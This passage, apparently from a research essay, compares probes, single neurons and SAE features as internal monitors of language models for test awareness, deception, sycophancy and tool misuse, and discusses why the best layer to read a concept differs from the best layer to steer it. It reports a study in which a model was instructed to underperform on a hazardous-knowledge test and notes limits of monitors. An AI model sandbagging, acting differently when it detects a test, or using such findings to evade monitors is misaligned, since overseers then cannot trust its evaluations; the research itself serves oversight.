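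Even a good probe doesn't predict whether the model will act on what it has recognised. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether models' answers to 1,000 prompts showed awareness of a test. For every model, at least 93.9% of the answers showed none. The correlation between the probe's score and the judge's was below 0.19 in every layer of every model, and in four of the six models the probe did no better than random directions. But when the team added the probe's direction to the stream, some models mentioned tests much more often. The average rating for Qwen3 8B rose by about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3, with the effect concentrated in a narrow band of layers.

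### Neurons, directions or SAE features

Monitors that use neurons avoid one problem with SAEs, whose dictionaries leave out part of the activations. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% was missing, and a concept could be in the missing part. A probe on the residual stream also avoids this problem, because it doesn't reconstruct the activations. It can also detect concepts that earlier layers computed, which the neurons in one layer may not show.

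Neurons are also cheap to monitor because the model calculates their activations anyway. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) scales each neuron's activation by the size of its layer's output:

$$\phi_i = \frac{a_i\,\|v_i\|}{\|\text{MLP output}\|}.$$

$\phi_i$ compares the size of neuron $i$'s contribution with that of the layer's whole output. The study averages $\phi_i$ over the relevant tokens and fits a sparse probe for each kind of tool misuse, so the finished monitor needs only the few neurons the probe kept.

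Reading a single neuron instead of a direction saves very little computation. Llama 3.1 8B has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with about 8 billion for the model itself. A single ReLU feature from an SAE takes the same amount of computation as a linear probe. An SAE that keeps only the $k$ strongest features takes more, because the monitor has to calculate every feature to find out which ones are kept. With 131,000 features, that adds about 540 million multiplications per token, or 7% of the model's computation.

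Accuracy matters more than these drawbacks, and probes that read directions tend to be more accurate. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, a sycophancy probe on the residual stream was more accurate than one on SAE features. The residual probe's weights were all small, whereas the SAE probe relied on a few features with large weights, which made its result easier to trace to particular neurons. SAE features may therefore be more useful for finding out why a monitor raised an alarm than for the detection itself.

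A concept may have a direction that works well as a probe but no SAE feature of its own. Nayan and colleagues compared their test-awareness direction in Gemma 3 1B with the features of a public SAE dictionary. No feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the direction, so none accounted for more than 4% of its squared length. Most of the features whose activation differed strongly between tests and ordinary use responded to formatting. The team treats the comparison as exploratory, but it suggests that either the dictionary missed the concept or the probe combined many clues about format.

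One comparison seems to favour SAE features. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered the model and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6\%}{58.6\% - 15.6\%}.$$

Steering with the test-awareness probe recovered less than 5%, while the best SAE feature recovered 25%, bringing accuracy to about 26%. But the probe came from layer 23 and the SAE features from layer 50, so the difference could be due to depth. A feature labelled as Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, so the effect wasn't specific to features about testing. Adding a prompt sentence that suggested real use recovered 83%.

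Choosing neurons by their descriptions is risky too. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded the active neurons that Transluce's tool listed for 54 moral prompts. About 5% had descriptions related to ethics. In versions of the trolley problem, a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five, the first such neuron was typically third on the list. Some other highly ranked neurons had descriptions that matched the setting, such as the lever that diverts the trolley. The team didn't intervene on any neurons, and they stress that a small share of ethics neurons doesn't mean ethics has a small role. For the same reason, a monitor that used only neurons with relevant descriptions could miss most of what determines the answer.

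### Why the most readable layer may be the wrong one to change

Reading a concept and changing it depend on different properties of a layer. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average activations with and without the concept, let $d$ be a direction of length 1, and let $s$ be the typical spread of activations along $d$. A probe along $d$ works well if

$$\frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_0)\cdot d}{s}$$

is large. If we add $\alpha d$ to the stream, a small change alters an output score by about

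$$\alpha\, g \cdot d,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the stream at that layer. The first quantity depends on what earlier layers have written, and the second on how later layers use it. Either can be large when the other is close to zero.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a model represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. Probes read this representation best at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect on the output. Making the same change past the midpoint of the network recovered most of the effect, which began near layer 36. The study proposed that the residual stream preserves the information until later layers use it.

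That doesn't fully explain why the early change had no effect, since the stream should preserve that change too. Later layers may infer the person's expertise again from other words in the conversation, whose activations are unchanged. The study predicts a larger gap between the two layers for attributes that a model has to infer than for those stated outright, which would fit this explanation.

The best layer for reading a concept can also come after the best layer for steering it. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), reading worked best at layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, while steering worked best at layer 20. This makes sense if the last layers contain a clear signal but too few layers remain to act on a change made there. The gaps in two other multimodal models were 10 and 9 layers. Still, reading accuracy and steering effect correlated at 0.36 to 0.55 across layers, so accuracy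 is a rough guide to where steering will work.

A probe that is equally accurate at every layer also can't show where interventions will have the most effect. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B told two kinds of task apart perfectly in all 32 layers, probably because the tasks used different words. Interventions, however, had their largest effect at layer 5.

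When steering fails, the change may have been too small. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found a direction that perfectly separated true from false even in contexts where the model usually answered falsely. Adding the direction at up to 8.6% of the stream's typical length didn't make the model more truthful. In one condition, the share of truthful answers stayed between 21% and 23% as the size of the change increased eightfold. Heidari and colleagues used changes of 20% to 100% of the average length when they got models to mention tests. A model may therefore use a concept even if small changes have no effect, but very large changes can damage its output in general.

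Changing one layer may also be too little. Nayan and colleagues found that steering test awareness at a single layer had almost no effect in three models. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B at layers 4, 9 and 15 together, its behaviour changed on three tasks, and random directions had no such effect. This is good evidence that the model can use the direction, but the result doesn't identify a single layer where this happens.

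These mismatches matter less for a monitor, which only has to detect the concept. A monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the signal it measures, as long as the signal keeps occurring with the behaviour. That correlation is less reliable when the model or its tasks change, so causal tests still help judge whether a monitor will keep working.

### Dedicated neurons or shared ones

The interference account gives reasons to expect safety-relevant concepts to have their own neurons and reasons to expect them to share. They vary in degree, and deception can occur alongside almost any topic, both of which increase the error caused by sharing a neuron. But they are rare in training text, which makes sharing more likely. In the earlier example of two features and one dimension, suppose each feature is present on one token in 10,000. The first should then have the dimension to itself only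 if it is about 10,000 times as important as the second. Whether a speaker is lying rarely affects the next word enough to make a deception feature that important.

The enumeration hypothesis is ambiguous here, as it was for languages. It predicts dedicated neurons if we count the few safety-relevant concepts as a separate set, and shared neurons if we don't.

The results mostly fit sharing. Gurnee and colleagues needed about a thousand neurons to detect false statements, Boxo and colleagues found dozens of directions for deception, and no SAE feature came close to Nayan and colleagues' direction for test awareness. Neurons for the source of a text are a useful contrast because they come from the same models and study as the falsehood probe. The interference account explains this contrast, because a text's source helps to predict almost every word in it. The enumeration hypothesis would again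 have to treat document sources as a separate set.

But these results don't prove superposition, because "deception", like "athlete", may be a union of narrower features. A model could have separate neurons for contradicting a document, exaggerating and keeping a secret.

Further training could also change which concepts get their own neurons. A chat model is trained on far more requests that it should refuse than a model trained only on web text, so under the interference account, refusal should become less distributed after this training. Heidari and colleagues found a related change in test awareness using checkpoints from several stages of Olmo 3's training. The direction for test awareness existed before instruction training, changed considerably during it, and then stayed almost the same. Steering also became effective in a narrower set of layers. These results concern directions in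 the stream, so they don't show whether the concept moved to fewer neurons. Sparse probes on the same checkpoints could test that directly.
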